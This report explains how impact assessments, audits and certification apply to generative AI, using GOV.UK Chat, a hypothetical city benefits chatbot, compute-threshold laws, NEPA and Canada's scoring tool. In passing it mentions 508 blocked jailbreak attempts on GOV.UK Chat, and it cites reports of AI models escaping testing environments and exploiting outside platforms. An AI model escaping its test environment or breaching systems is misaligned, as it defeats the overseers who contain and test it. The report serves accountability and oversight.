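# Adapting Impact Assessments, Audits and Other Established Checks to Generative AI

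## What impact assessments and audits do, and why generative AI strains them

An organisation carries out an impact assessment, normally before a decision, to work out whom a project may affect, how, and what to do about it. An auditor checks a system, an organisation or a claim against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Both practices are older than AI. Governments use impact assessments for the environment, health, transport and human rights, as the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Impact Assessments for Artificial Intelligence* describes, and accountants have long audited company accounts.

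Impact assessments and audits of AI began with software that scores or sorts people. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending for US courts, and reported racial bias. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) treats that work as a model case of an AI audit. In 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research group, proposed the "algorithmic impact assessment". Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound, video or code in answer to open-ended requests, is harder to check than a program that produces scores.

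### One product, taken apart

GOV.UK Chat is a chatbot that answers questions about tax, benefits, visas and other UK public services. The Government Digital Service (GDS), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), builds and runs it. Readers can use DSIT's public record of how the tool works, *GOV.UK Chat*, to distinguish three layers that people often treat as one.

The bottom layer is the model, Claude Sonnet 4, which the US company Anthropic trained. Claude is a general-purpose model, so Anthropic's customers can put it to many uses that Anthropic did not choose. GDS has built a system around it, meaning the model together with its instructions, filters, tools and interface. The system includes a database of about 100,000 GOV.UK pages, cut into roughly 700,000 passages. When a question comes in, the software finds the passages closest to it in meaning and gives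 them to the model, with instructions to answer only from them. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that one filter blocks unsuitable questions before the model replies and another checks the answer afterwards. The application is what GDS uses the system for, which is helping people find and understand official guidance. If an employer built a system on the same model to screen job applicants, that would be a different application and would put different people at risk.

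Anthropic is the model's developer. GDS is the system's developer and also its deployer, the organisation that puts it to use for other people. Often a company buys a finished system and is only a deployer.

A finding about one layer does not carry over to the next. Tests of Claude alone cannot show whether the GDS filters work, and a good result for GOV.UK Chat is not evidence about the hiring tool. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls it an abstraction error when an assessor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole.

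### Five words that people use interchangeably

Bogen (2025) complains in *Assessing AI* that the terms auditing, impact assessment, evaluation and assurance are losing their meaning because people use them interchangeably. This confusion causes practical problems. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to make it misbehave, is one example. Bogen points out that a client who wants to discover unforeseen harms needs a wide mix of testers with free rein, while a client who wants to know whether one safeguard works may do better with specialists and a fixed protocol. A client who orders "a red team" without specifying its purpose may pay for the wrong kind.

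An impact assessment is used to work out whom a project could affect and whether it should go ahead in its proposed form. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023), a survey of methods, finds five usual components: identifying risks, ranking them, planning how to address them, monitoring them and communicating the results. The organisation behind the project usually carries out the assessment early on, and should then change the project or drop it. In its first GOV.UK Chat experiment, the Government Digital Service (GDS) made a data protection impact assessment, which is a study of the risks to people whose personal data an organisation handles. As part of that work, the team removed pages containing personal data from the system so that it could not send them to the model, according to GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024).

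An evaluation is a test that measures what a model or system can do, or tends to do. Developers often run evaluations after every change. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) puts the chatbot's accuracy at 90%, up from 76% at the earliest benchmark. Someone still has to decide whether 90% is good enough for questions about visas.

An auditor could treat that same 90% as a claim to check, asking how GDS picked the questions, who marked the answers and against what standard. The evaluation then becomes evidence for the audit, and a board, regulator or customer can act on the auditor's report. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, audits usually take place once a system is in use, but DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* includes compliance audits at every stage from scoping to retirement.

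An auditor needs stated criteria before starting, whereas people making an impact assessment are partly trying to find out what they should worry about. This distinguishes the two better than the Bipartisan Policy Center's test, which is whether the organisation brings in a third party. Verma and colleagues describe companies' internal audit teams, and outsiders often carry out human rights impact assessments.

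In certification, an independent body tests a product, service, organisation or person against a set standard and attests that it passed. The certificate lets buyers and regulators rely on the result without repeating the work. Certification can be part of a conformity assessment, in which a maker shows that a product meets legal requirements before selling it. Assurance is the umbrella term, which DSIT applies to all the measuring, evaluating and communicating that helps people judge whether an AI system meets relevant criteria, regardless of who does the work or when.

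### Who does the checking

The standard vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. A first-party assessor is an organisation that either provides what is being assessed or is itself being assessed. A second-party assessor has a user's interest in what is being assessed, as a purchaser does; the standard also includes consumer groups and some regulators in this category. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

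ISO/IEC count an assessment as first-party even if a consultant carries it out, provided the consultant acts for the organisation and under its control. In the ISO wording that Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces, a first party issues a declaration and a third party issues a certification.

GOV.UK Chat shows how the lines between first-, second- and third-party checks can blur. GDS carries out a first-party check when it scores its own chatbot's answers. It carried out a second-party check, as a customer, when it compared several companies' models before choosing Claude. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, then tried to break the chatbot's safeguards. AISI is outside the GDS team, but both belong to DSIT, so a strict reader of the standard might not accept its tests as third-party.

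Outside auditors are more credible than a company's own staff, who have reasons to be lenient, but they often see little, whereas staff can see everything. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators of the leading models had only the access that ordinary users have. An audit's level of assurance, meaning how much confidence it deserves, depends on the auditor's access and the work the auditor did with it.

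### What the older checks take for granted

Environmental assessors, product testers and accountants developed their methods to check things like a road, a kettle or a year's accounts. Such things have a known purpose and stay roughly the same after the check. One party is responsible for them, people broadly agree on how to measure the harm, and a reasonable number of tests shows how they behave. No real object ever fitted these five assumptions perfectly, but generative AI strains all of them at once.

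The easiest difficulty to see is that generative AI often lacks a fixed purpose. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, ties much of its assessment to a system's "intended purpose". The European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, describes this as the use that the provider specifies in instructions, sales material and technical documents. (A provider is, roughly, a developer that puts a system or model on the market under its own name.) GOV.UK Chat has a clear intended purpose, yet people can type whatever they like into its open text box. GDS had to build a router to separate greetings and requests for advice from questions that official guidance can answer, and some pilot users wanted an adviser who could see their personal records. The difficulty is worse for the underlying model. The Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct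 tasks, which is close to saying that it has no particular purpose. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) objects that the Act's term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" depends on an intended purpose without settling whether the provider, the deployer or someone else decides that purpose. The Act's wording makes that objection only half right, because the definition of intended purpose names the provider. But the definition refers to the provider of a system, so an assessor of the underlying model has no intended purpose to start from.

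The system being assessed also keeps changing. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that GOV.UK Chat first ran on the technology behind ChatGPT and later moved to Claude. GDS designed it so that engineers can swap in newer models. Its content changes too, because its index takes in GOV.UK pages as departments publish or revise them. In DSIT's record, GDS lists a data protection impact assessment, a security design review and an IT health check, all completed in September 2025, for a four-week test with at most 2,000 users. In May 2026 GDS opened the chatbot to everyone using the GOV.UK app, which had 563,000 registered users. A month later, the record, dated October 2025, still described the small test. GDS may well have repeated the assessments in the meantime, but the public could not tell from the record. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion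 about a leading AI system can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

Responsibility for GOV.UK Chat is split between Anthropic, which trained the model; Amazon, which hosts it and supplies the search component; and GDS, which built the rest. GDS can notice that a new version of Claude gives worse answers and switch to another, but it cannot repair the model. The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) has even less control over its own chatbot. According to DBT's record, *AI chatbot*, the development team controls two main aspects, the web pages the tool draws on and the topics that steer a conversation. Retrieval relies on Microsoft Bing's indexing, and the model at release was OpenAI's GPT-5. European law makes some attempt to divide responsibility. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, explains that a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes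 a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and is then responsible only for the modification. That is fair to the company, but it also means that an assessor may need evidence from several organisations, some of which have no duty to the assessor.

Published scores measure harm less fully than they appear to. GDS had to define success for itself, and settled on six criteria: whether answers stick to the retrieved guidance, whether they are relevant, accurate, complete and consistent, and whether they avoid embarrassing or inappropriate content. These are sensible, but they all describe answers, and none measures what happens to people who rely on bad ones. GDS marks an answer as accurate only if it meets every standard for published content, and says that failing answers often cover only part of a question. An answer that omits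 a deadline could fail the same test as one that omits a link, though the first might cost a claimant months of benefit and the second might do no harm. Measures are no more settled outside GDS. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) states that technical standards for AI and for its assurance are still developing, and cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could themselves lead to harm. The "up to" and the "may" make that figure imprecise.

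The last assumption is that tests can sample behaviour. This works fairly well for everyday questions. In the larger pilot, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions, and GDS staff scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs by hand, equal to about 4.5% of the number of questions. Sampling works less well for deliberate attacks. Across two pilots, GDS counted 508 attempts to jailbreak the chatbot, or trick it into an inappropriate or harmful response, and reports that its safeguards stopped all of them. If future attackers behaved just like those 508, and independently of one another, a tester could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.6% of attempts, or one in 170, would succeed. But attackers read about each other's methods and try new ones, so those conditions don't hold. The count also leaves out any successful attempts that nobody noticed. AISI and the IT health check both found the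 chatbot resilient overall, but both warned that nobody could guarantee that every attempt would fail.

### What carries over

Much of the older practice needs no adapting. It is still useful to name a person who must answer for decisions. GDS, for example, names its Director of Products and Services as the senior responsible owner for GOV.UK Chat. A written account of what the team decided and which alternatives it rejected is also still useful. Bogen adds that assessors should say which version of a system they examined and that evaluators should set the threshold for concern before they run the test, both of which are familiar laboratory practices.

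Outside scrutiny also remains valuable. Brundage and colleagues report that tests by AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems in models, which the developers addressed before release. These cases do not show how many problems the testers missed, but they do show that outsiders can find problems insiders had not fixed. Older causes of failure still apply, because nothing about generative AI makes self-certification or financially dependent auditors safer. Brundage and colleagues trace the Boeing 737 MAX disasters partly to excessive self-certification, and the failures at Enron and Wirecard to auditors who depended on a few large clients for most of their revenue.

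The five strains affect the established regimes at different points. The last column of the table below gives the weakness most likely to matter when someone applies each regime to an algorithmic system, generative or not.

| Regime | Field of origin | Question answered | Timing | Usual assessor | Main weakness on algorithmic systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental impact assessment | Construction and land use | What will this project do to its surroundings? | Before approval | Project's promoter or a public agency | Expects one project in one place |
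| Data protection impact assessment | Privacy law | What risks does this use of personal data create for people? | Before the use begins | Organisation using the data | Can miss harms that involve no personal data |
| Human rights or algorithmic impact assessment | Human rights practice and public administration | Whose rights or interests could suffer? | Before use, with later reviews | The organisation or its consultants | Broad questions with few agreed measures |
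| Bias audit | Discrimination law | Do outcomes differ between groups? | During development or use | Internal or outside auditor | Needs decisions to count, which open-ended text seldom supplies |
| Penetration testing and red teaming | Computer security | Can an attacker make it fail? | Before release, then repeatedly | Specialist testers | Finds failures but cannot show that none remain |
| Safety case | Nuclear power, aviation and similar engineering | Is it safe enough for this use in this setting? | Before operation, then updated | Developer or operator writes it; a reviewer challenges it | Leans on tests that cover only part of the behaviour |
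| Product certification | Consumer goods and machinery | Does the product meet the standard? | Before sale | Independent certification body | The product changes after the certificate |
| Management-system certification | Industrial quality control | Does the organisation follow sound procedures? | At intervals | Independent certification body | Sound procedures can still yield harmful outputs |
| Bank model validation | Banking | Does the model work for the bank's purpose? | Before use, then at intervals | Bank staff who did not build the model | Buyers of an outside model seldom see its data or design |
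| Financial audit | Company accounts | Are the accounts free of serious misstatement? | Yearly, after the fact | Outside accounting firm | AI has no settled counterpart to accounting standards |

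## Deciding what to assess, who must do it and when

Anyone who commissions a check must first decide what the assessor will examine. Suppose a city in the EU hires a software firm to build a chatbot that advises residents on housing support, child benefit and disability payments. The firm builds it on a general-purpose model from a large American developer. It supplies the city's benefit rules, writes the instructions and adds filters, but does not retrain the model. An auditor could examine the American developer, its model or the finished chatbot, and would find different faults in each.

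### Three layers of audit

*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes auditing the companies that develop the models, the models themselves and the applications built on them. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) extends this scheme from systems that generate text to those that generate images, audio and code.

In a governance audit, the auditor studies how the developer runs its projects, including who is responsible for each risk, how managers control quality, and what records staff keep of design choices, training data and tests. Of the three audits, this one requires the most access to the developer's premises, documents and staff. The auditor may find that nobody was responsible for a known weakness, or that the developer has no procedure for warning customers before it changes a model. A governance audit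 does not establish whether the city's chatbot gets the child benefit rules right.

A model audit takes place after initial training and before other companies build on the model. Mökander and colleagues suggest testing at least four characteristics: performance on varied tasks, robustness to unexpected or hostile input, the difficulty of extracting training data, and truthfulness. The auditor needs much the same technical access as the developer, including the training data. The results only weakly predict how a model will perform in a particular use. TruthfulQA, for example, tests truthfulness with 817 questions in 38 subject areas, but a model with a high score may still be unreliable in a specialised field such as municipal benefits. A model auditor also cannot conclude much about unjust discrimination, because what counts as unjust depends on the setting and the local law.

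An application audit has two parts. The auditor first checks that the chatbot's purpose is lawful and within the uses the model developer intends. The auditor then studies how its answers affect the people who receive them, regardless of that purpose, and continues to do so after launch. Auditors often need only ordinary user access. With that access, an auditor might discover that the chatbot gives worse advice to residents writing in a second language, but could seldom tell whether the firm's filters or the model's training caused the problem.

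Results should pass between the layers. The application auditor takes the model auditor's list of limitations and checks whether the firm designed around them. Records of what went wrong in use go back to the model developer, which should use them to revise the model and its documentation. The governance auditor checks that the developer has a way to receive and act on those records. Different auditors can assess different layers, since few organisations have experts in all of corporate management, machine learning and welfare benefits.

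In the 2024 paper, Mökander and colleagues argue that some faults, such as badly chosen training data, are easier to manage at their source. That seems a good reason to audit models as well as applications, even though applications are where people get hurt. If a hundred cities built on the same model, their auditors could each find the same fault, but none of the cities could repair it.

The scheme is detailed, but the evidence for it is limited. It is based on a review of 126 documents and more than 20 interviews rather than a trial of the three audits together. It also leaves out governance audits of firms that build on other companies' models, because there are too many of them. The software firm in the example would therefore not face a governance audit, even though a careless change to its filters could quickly make the chatbot much worse. Before signing a contract, the city can partly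 fill this gap by asking who at the firm approves changes.

### The case for examining the whole company

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, should assess the whole company to avoid abstraction errors. For example, an auditor may examine a well-behaved public chatbot and miss a riskier version that the company built for one customer. The company may alter a filter or connect a new tool after the audit without changing the model. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still help cause harm when software chains many of its actions together. A company may also protect its public service well but its stored models poorly, so a thief could run a stolen copy without safeguards. At least two frontier companies have had AI research secrets stolen.

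Auditors therefore need to examine a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance together. Hardware matters partly because records of its use can reveal a large training run that the company did not disclose.

The sharpest difference from the three-layer scheme concerns models that a company uses only internally. Mökander and colleagues place the model audit before release and design application audits for products that others build on the model. A developer could therefore let an unreleased model write code or run experiments for months, and only the governance auditor would have much reason to ask about it. Yet a model can do damage without reaching a customer. The Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments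 and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the engrossed bill (a text from before final passage) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* require the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

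Brundage and colleagues argue from cases and do not measure how often narrow audits have misled people. Whole-company audits also take a lot of time and work. They estimate that a basic audit of one system takes a few weeks to a few months and a moderately deep audit of the company takes at least months, and they judged the two most demanding levels not yet feasible in January 2026. The effort seems justified for a frontier developer because so many other organisations depend on it. The city could not commission such an audit, but its auditor can start with the chatbot and treat any audit of the model developer as evidence about a supplier.

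### What makes a check due

Legislators who don't want to wait for a client to order a check need a trigger. The main ones now on the books are these:

| Law | Trigger | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Training compute above 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption of "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm | Applies to new models since August 2025 |
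| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | The use appears on a list, whatever the size of the model | Applies to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | Training compute above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties if revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |

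Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes how closely the three states' laws match. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the laws' compute figure to an earlier US presidential order, Executive Order 14110 of 2023.

Training compute is convenient because a developer can estimate it before training starts. A common rule of thumb is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is above the EU threshold and well below the American one.

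As computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers more models that are no longer exceptional. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. California's Department of Technology must therefore review the definitions every year and recommend updates to the legislature, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains.

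The same compute threshold can miss dangerous models. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers increasingly improve models through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good results, and by giving models more computing time to answer. The New York and Illinois texts count reinforcement learning towards the total, but not the computing done when a model answers. A developer can also train a small model on the output of a large one and get similar abilities at far lower cost. The first version of New York's act covered such "distilled" models if they cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended text has no such provision.

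A developer's revenue is a fair guide to whether it can afford compliance, but a poor guide to whether it is dangerous. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains SB 53's combination of revenue and compute tests as a way to reach the largest developers and riskiest models while sparing smaller companies and weaker systems. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that the bill's sponsors raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to answer opponents. New York originally tested whether a developer had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models, then switched to California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes. The switch helps a start-up that has spent a billion dollars on training and sold almost nothing, because it must still publish a basic report on each new frontier model but not a framework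 for managing catastrophic risk. Conversely, a retail group with huge sales could face the full set of duties after training one mediocre model above the compute threshold. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* also reports a concern that companies will arrange their affairs to stay just under one of the thresholds.

The heaviest American duties apply only to a company that meets both thresholds, so a gap in either test can leave a risky model uncovered. Brundage and colleagues mention the opposite design, in which meeting any one of several thresholds would be enough and some thresholds would target particular dangers. This design would miss fewer risky models but burden more harmless ones.

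Measured capability is closer to what legislators care about. For their own purposes, Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. This excludes a specialised biology model that does badly on general tests, even if its specialised capabilities are dangerous. Relying on capability is also difficult in practice because someone, usually the developer, has to test a model before anyone knows whether a test is required. The European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk, using evidence such as test results and user numbers. New York and Illinois leave each large developer to define the capabilities that would call for precautions.

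A trigger tied to use does not depend on the model's size. The AI Act's high-risk list, for example, includes evaluating people's eligibility for essential public benefits. Such a list can cover a simple program in a listed field, although the Act exempts some that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks. The list can also leave out a powerful chatbot whose stated purpose is general information. Providers make the first classification themselves, and organisations given that choice may decide that the law does not cover them, as employers appear to have done under New York City's hiring-audit law.

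A material change can also trigger a new check. New York and Illinois require a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" frontier model, but each large developer sets its own criteria for what is substantial. Loose criteria let important changes go unreported, while very strict ones would require reports for routine updates. Neither would cover a software firm that changes the instructions it gives a model without changing the model itself.

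California may rely less on size in future. In November 2026, the Governor of California released recommendations, which are not law, calling for baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats which companies to cover as a choice California still has to make, even under SB 53.

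### Dividing the work on the benefits chatbot

The three American laws place no duties on the city or the software firm, because neither trains a frontier model. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that New York's act does not regulate deployers as a separate class. In *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, Peltz and Lawrence (2025) expect the act to affect most businesses indirectly, through customers' checks on their suppliers.

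In the EU, the requirements depend on what the chatbot is for. If it only explains the rules, it probably falls outside the AI Act's high-risk list, and the main duty under the Act is to make sure residents know they are dealing with a machine. If it asks about income and household and tells people whether they qualify, it looks much more like an evaluation of eligibility, which is on that list. The city would be wise to plan for the high-risk rules, even though a lawyer could argue that an informal estimate is not the city's decision, because a resident who drops a valid claim after such an estimate still loses the money. The city has until 2 December 2027, the new starting date for this category according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The EU postponed the date in a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to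 Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

Under the Act, a public authority also counts as a provider if it has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. If the city launches a high-risk chatbot as its own, it may have to produce the technical documentation and complete the conformity assessment, even though the software firm holds nearly all the evidence. The city therefore has to secure access to that evidence in the contract, before work begins.

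Beyond the legal minimum, each check should go to the organisation that can act on the result. The city decides whether residents need a chatbot at all, assesses who could lose money or privacy, and sets the error rate it will tolerate. Its caseworkers should mark a sample of answers, since they know the rules and the people. The firm tests the assembled system, including its filters and its search of the benefit rules, and repeats the tests after each change. It also checks that the model developer allows the model to be used for benefits advice. The developer tests the model, protects it from theft and submits to any governance audit, because its customers cannot do those things.

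None of them can do this work without information from the others:

| From | To | Information | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Software firm | Model version, permitted uses, supported languages, known weaknesses, notice of changes | Reject unsuitable uses; know when to retest |
| Software firm | City | Model version, test questions and results, filter settings, record of changes | Decide whether to launch, continue or stop |
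| City | Software firm | New benefit rules, needs of likely users, complaints, wrong answers that caseworkers find | Correct the system and improve its tests |
| Software firm | Model developer | Repeatable examples of faults that filters and instructions cannot fix | Revise the model or its documentation |

Some of this information will be public. The New York and Illinois texts require frontier developers to publish a model's intended uses, general restrictions and supported languages. If many residents speak Somali and the developer does not list it, the firm knows it must test in Somali itself. The AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on those models. From 2028 the city could read a redacted audit report on a large developer, if the final Illinois law keeps the publication duty in the General Assembly's engrossed bill.

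Getting information about harm back to the developer is harder. The New York and Illinois texts define catastrophic risk by events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and their incident-reporting rules cover little else. A wrong answer that causes a family to lose three months of housing support falls far below that threshold. The city and the firm will have to write a channel for reporting such harm into their own contracts, and the firm may have little bargaining power with a developer that has thousands of other customers.

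## Impact assessment on the environmental model

Before the city signs a contract for its benefits chatbot, it needs to know whether residents need one, what else might help them, and who would be harmed if it went wrong. US federal agencies have had to study similar questions for roads, dams and pipelines since 1970, under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). People who designed impact assessments for algorithms borrowed from that procedure but left out some of its strongest parts.

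### The American procedure, step by step

An agency that plans to fund a highway or grant a permit starts with screening. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that advises on the act, sets out the steps in its flowchart *The NEPA Process* (2026). The agency first checks whether NEPA applies, then whether the project is of a type it has already found to be normally harmless. If so, a "categorical exclusion" usually ends the review. The Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025) reports that the vast majority of cases end this way.

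If no exclusion or earlier review covers the project, the agency considers whether significant effects are reasonably foreseeable. If they are not, or if the agency is unsure, it writes an environmental assessment of up to 75 pages, normally within a year. The assessment leads either to a finding of no significant impact or to the full procedure, an environmental impact statement. The statement runs 150 to 300 pages and should take no more than two years.

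The full procedure starts with scoping, in which the agency announces its plan and invites the public to suggest effects and alternatives to study. The agency then drafts the statement, which must cover foreseeable effects, resources that could not be recovered, and a reasonable range of alternatives. According to the House Natural Resources Committee (2025), the draft is usually followed by at least 45 days of public comment, a final statement, a 30-day wait, and a record of decision. The company behind the project may write the documents, but the lead agency is responsible for their contents.

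NEPA does not require the agency to choose the least harmful option. In the Supreme Court's words, the act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". An agency can publish a prediction of serious damage and build the road anyway, but if it skips the study, opponents can sue. Until December 2026, a judge who found a serious flaw would ordinarily cancel the approval (Hite, 2025, *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*).

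It is hard to tell how much this improves decisions, since nobody can observe what road the agency would have built without the study. Harvard EELP, the university's environmental and energy law programme, says that information about a project's design or its alternatives has changed many decisions for the better, but gives no count. The studies are also a burden. In 2025 the Supreme Court complained that agencies afraid of lawsuits were taking ever more time over ever longer statements. A long statement written to survive a lawsuit does not necessarily help an official choose.

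### How courts, agencies and Congress narrowed it

That complaint came in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a proposed railway serving Utah's oil fields. SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* records the 8–0 judgment of May 2025. The Court held that courts must give agencies "substantial" deference, and that an agency need not study upstream or downstream projects that are separate in time or place. The railway's study therefore did not have to cover oil drilling at one end of the line or refining at the other. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the old standard or invented a new one. Either way, agencies now have more say over what their studies cover.

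In mid-2025 several large departments issued new procedures that limited public comment and made publishing a draft statement optional. According to Harvard EELP's *Environmental Justice Tracker*, the procedures also bar agencies from doing new research for a review. Previously, an agency that cited past reviews as grounds for a new exclusion had to monitor finished projects to see whether the predictions in those reviews had come true. Guidance issued in April 2026 dropped this useful requirement.

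Congress then restricted lawsuits over environmental reviews through the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2026. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) reports that opponents now have 150 days to sue instead of six years, that only people who commented during the public comment period may sue, and that a court can only send a flawed review back for correction. Agencies have until 1 June 2027 to rewrite their procedures.

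People can still sue and win under the bill, so the Democratic leaders quoted in CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026) overstated its effect when they said that it "eliminates judicial review". But an agency that risks only having to correct a study has less reason to do it properly the first time. The rule about commenters could also cause problems under the 2025 procedures. If an agency publishes no draft, residents may have to object at the scoping stage, before seeing the analysis they might want to challenge. How often that happens will depend on the procedures that agencies write by June.

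### From railways to algorithms

The AI Now Institute's 2018 proposal, by Dillon Reisman and colleagues, would have public agencies review algorithms roughly as they review highways under NEPA. An agency would assess its own automated decision systems for effects on fairness and on affected communities, and give outside researchers a way to examine them over time. It would tell the public about a system before acquiring it and invite comments. People could then challenge an inadequate assessment or a harmful use. The Bipartisan Policy Center describes the aim as helping communities judge "where—or if—their use is appropriate", which leaves open the possibility of having no system at all.

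Several features of environmental assessment did not carry over. The comparison of alternatives, which is central to an environmental statement, was not one of the proposal's main elements. The proposal also had no statute behind it, so an agency that ignored it risked nothing in court. Finally, an assessor of the benefits chatbot has no equivalent to the hydrology, toxicology and decades of measurements that environmental assessors can draw on.

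Companies that adopted impact assessments kept even less of the environmental model. *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024), written for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, draws on a workshop, meetings and interviews with more than 60 companies. The companies typically start an assessment, gather information about the model and system, weigh risks against benefits, and then choose and test ways to manage the risks. This is a sensible internal routine, but it doesn't include a draft for outsiders to read or a published decision.

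It is also harder to decide where the project ends when assessing generative AI. A railway has a mapped route, so an agency can at least argue about which effects are separate from it. Nearly all the effects of a general-purpose model arise downstream, in uses that other organisations choose. An assessor who applied the reasoning of *Seven County* to a model developer would have very little to study. The city could likewise treat the model's training as somebody else's project and a resident's decision to abandon a claim as the resident's own. An impact assessment for generative AI has to state which of these effects it covers and who is studying the rest.

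### Scoring the benefits chatbot the Canadian way

Canada's federal government turned the idea into a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which departments complete for automated decision systems. The version the Bipartisan Policy Center describes has 48 questions about risk and 33 about mitigation, and later versions are longer. The risk questions produce a raw impact score based on factors such as the system's design, its data and the type of decision, and the mitigation questions produce a second score. The two scores determine how much oversight the system needs.

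Canadian rules don't bind a city in the EU, but the questionnaire is public and the city's staff could fill it in. They would first need to check whether their chatbot is in scope. The Canadian directive that goes with the questionnaire covers systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. As under the AI Act, a chatbot that estimates eligibility is more likely to be covered than one that only explains the rules. This example assumes the city is assessing a chatbot that estimates eligibility.

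Many answers would raise the raw score. The residents are often poor or ill, a wrong verdict could cost them months of income, the system handles personal data, and nobody can fully explain the model's wording. If the answers total 58% of the available risk points, the system falls in Level III, because Canada's method divides the scale into four levels at 25%, 50% and 75%.

The mitigation answers can then change the result. If they earn at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the method deducts 15% of the raw score (not 15 percentage points):

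58% × (1 − 0.15) = 49.3%

The chatbot drops to Level II, a substantial change because the directive requires a human to make the final decision at Level III but lets a system decide without direct human involvement at Level II. For the city, the equivalent difference would be whether a caseworker has to confirm a negative verdict before a resident relies on it.

Deducting points for mitigation makes some sense, because testing data and setting up an appeal route make a system safer, and the deduction gives departments a reason to do this work. But the deduction is crude. With it, any raw score from just over 50% to about 58.8% drops from Level III to Level II, while a department with 79% of the mitigation points gets no deduction. The method also pools the mitigation points, so strong answers on privacy can make up for weak ones on appeals. The deduction is the same whether or not the safeguards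 address the risks that raised the score. In this example, the city could lose its most important safeguard, the caseworker, because it has other safeguards in place.

A city that adopts the tool should therefore report the raw score next to the final one and base its duties on the raw score, unless it can show which safeguard reduces which risk. It should also use the thresholds from the version in force at the time, because Canada revises both the tool and the directive.

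The questionnaire suits a system that makes one kind of decision better than it suits a chatbot. The same chatbot could explain child benefit, guess at someone's eligibility and draft an appeal letter, and a single score averages over all of these uses. The questionnaire includes a question about whether the department considered an alternative without automation, but a department can answer it without working out that alternative. Consultation earns mitigation points but is not a required stage. Departments must publish their completed assessments, which is more than most companies do, but only after settling the answers.

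### Paperwork, and who decides what an impact is

Firms may be able to satisfy a duty to assess impacts by filling in forms. *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) argues that lawyers and managers translate a broad public duty into internal procedures that suit the business, then point to those procedures as proof of compliance, while the engineers may change very little.

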